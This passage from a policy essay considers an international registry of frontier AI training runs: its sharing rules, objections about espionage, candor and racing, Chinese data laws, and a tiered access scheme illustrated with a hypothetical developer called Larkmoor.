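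4. Members may not pass entries to an intelligence service, a state-owned company or an AI developer. Officials who read entries may not work for a developer for a fixed period afterwards, perhaps two years.
5. Members and the secretariat must meet a common security standard and admit outside inspectors. Belfield describes a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization, on which only the top levels offer protection against states. A registry of future training runs should aim for those.
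6. A member must report a suspected leak to the sender and the secretariat within a day. The sender then tells the developer, which may need to change its plans or its security.
7. A sender may immediately stop sending entries to a particular member without leaving the registry. The suspended member must delete what it holds and pass a new inspection before transfers resume.

The ban on intelligence use would be awkward for the United States, because the NSA already helps decide which models the federal testing program covers. The US government would need another office, probably in Commerce, to read foreign entries. Other governments might reasonably doubt that the office would keep those entries from the NSA.

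### Objections to sharing

A member government could use the registry for spying without making anything public. If a Chinese official read Larkmoor's start date and passed it privately to a Chinese developer, American officials might never find out. The secretariat could log every reader and round the figures slightly differently in each member's copy, which would help trace a published leak but not a private conversation. The agreement's ban on commercial use would then be almost impossible to enforce. The only dependable protection is to withhold the date until after the model's release.

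Developers may also write less candid filings if they expect foreign readers. Moran's bill would protect candor by preventing federal, state and local authorities from using an incident report to regulate the developer or take action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. The bill would not bind foreign governments. If the US government forwarded Larkmoor's report, the EU's AI Office could use it to open an investigation that ended in a fine. The information agreement's limit on enforcement is therefore essential, though EU regulators may be reluctant to ignore evidence of a violation.

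Even then, some loss of candor seems unavoidable. Charnock and colleagues accept that high-level summaries can reduce public embarrassment but can't remove the risk that regulators will find a company's practices concerning. The problem is worse for narratives than for numbers, because a false chip count is easier to detect than a vague account of an incident, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Employees can also correct a misleading report. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes it for dropping the earlier draft's protection for employees against retaliation. Fewer employees will come forward without that protection.

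The registry might also speed up the race it is meant to slow. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly revealed a large shift of compute toward internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own work. Governments could react the same way to news of a rival country's large run. But a government that knows nothing about its rivals' runs may assume the worst and race anyway. It's unclear which effect would be larger, but reporting compute in broad ranges should reduce the pressure created by disclosure and still provide some reassurance.

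The United States also has reason to hesitate because it would supply many entries and receive few. This objection is strongest for a registry limited to allies, since most of them have no frontier developer. One reply is that the EU can already demand much of the same information, so the United States would give up less by sharing it than it seems. Another is that allies can contribute test results, inspectors and knowledge of where advanced chips go. Belfield's proposed agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without developers a reason to accept its rules. But the main benefit for the United States would be reliable information about Chinese training runs, which an allied registry could not provide.

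### China's data rules and tiered access

Chinese law would make it hard for a developer in China to file directly with a registry. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. A registry's secretariat may be neither, but companies must also pass a government security assessment before they export "important data", a category based on the harm that a leak could do to national security or the economy. The plan for a frontier training run might qualify, and officials could also treat it as a state secret.

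None of these laws prevents the Chinese government from sending the information itself. Article 36 allows for treaties and for cooperation based on equality and reciprocity, and China already makes declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A registry that received its entries from governments would therefore suit Chinese law better than one that relied on companies. But the Chinese government would then decide what to leave out, as the US government would with its classified runs.

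Audit inspections show that China's position can change under pressure. For years Chinese authorities prevented American inspectors from fully examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Access to advanced chips might provide similar leverage to access to American exchanges, though it would weaken as China's own chips improved.

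Universal membership doesn't have to mean equal access. A registry could give different readers different parts of Larkmoor's filing:

| Reader | What the reader would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Larkmoor's name and a compute range | After release |
| All member governments | The same, plus a hash of the full notice | When training starts |
| A few secretariat staff | Start date, exact compute and chip count | Before training starts |
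| Governments with a separate agreement with the United States | Test scores and the incident report | When they need them |
| Inspectors visiting Larkmoor | Detailed network plans | During the visit |

Classified scores would stay with the US government. China could join without seeing Larkmoor's incident report, and Britain could see it under its own agreement. Congress could require officials to send the training notice to the secretariat and let them decide who receives the rest.

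Tiered access has its own drawbacks. China would learn in March that Larkmoor had begun a large run, even from just a name and a compute range, and the United States would have to decide whether getting the same information about Chinese developers justified that disclosure. Members would also have to trust the secretariat's staff, since they couldn't check the exact figures themselves. A government that didn't trust the staff might submit only the hash, but then nobody could add up the two halves of a run that a developer had split between countries.
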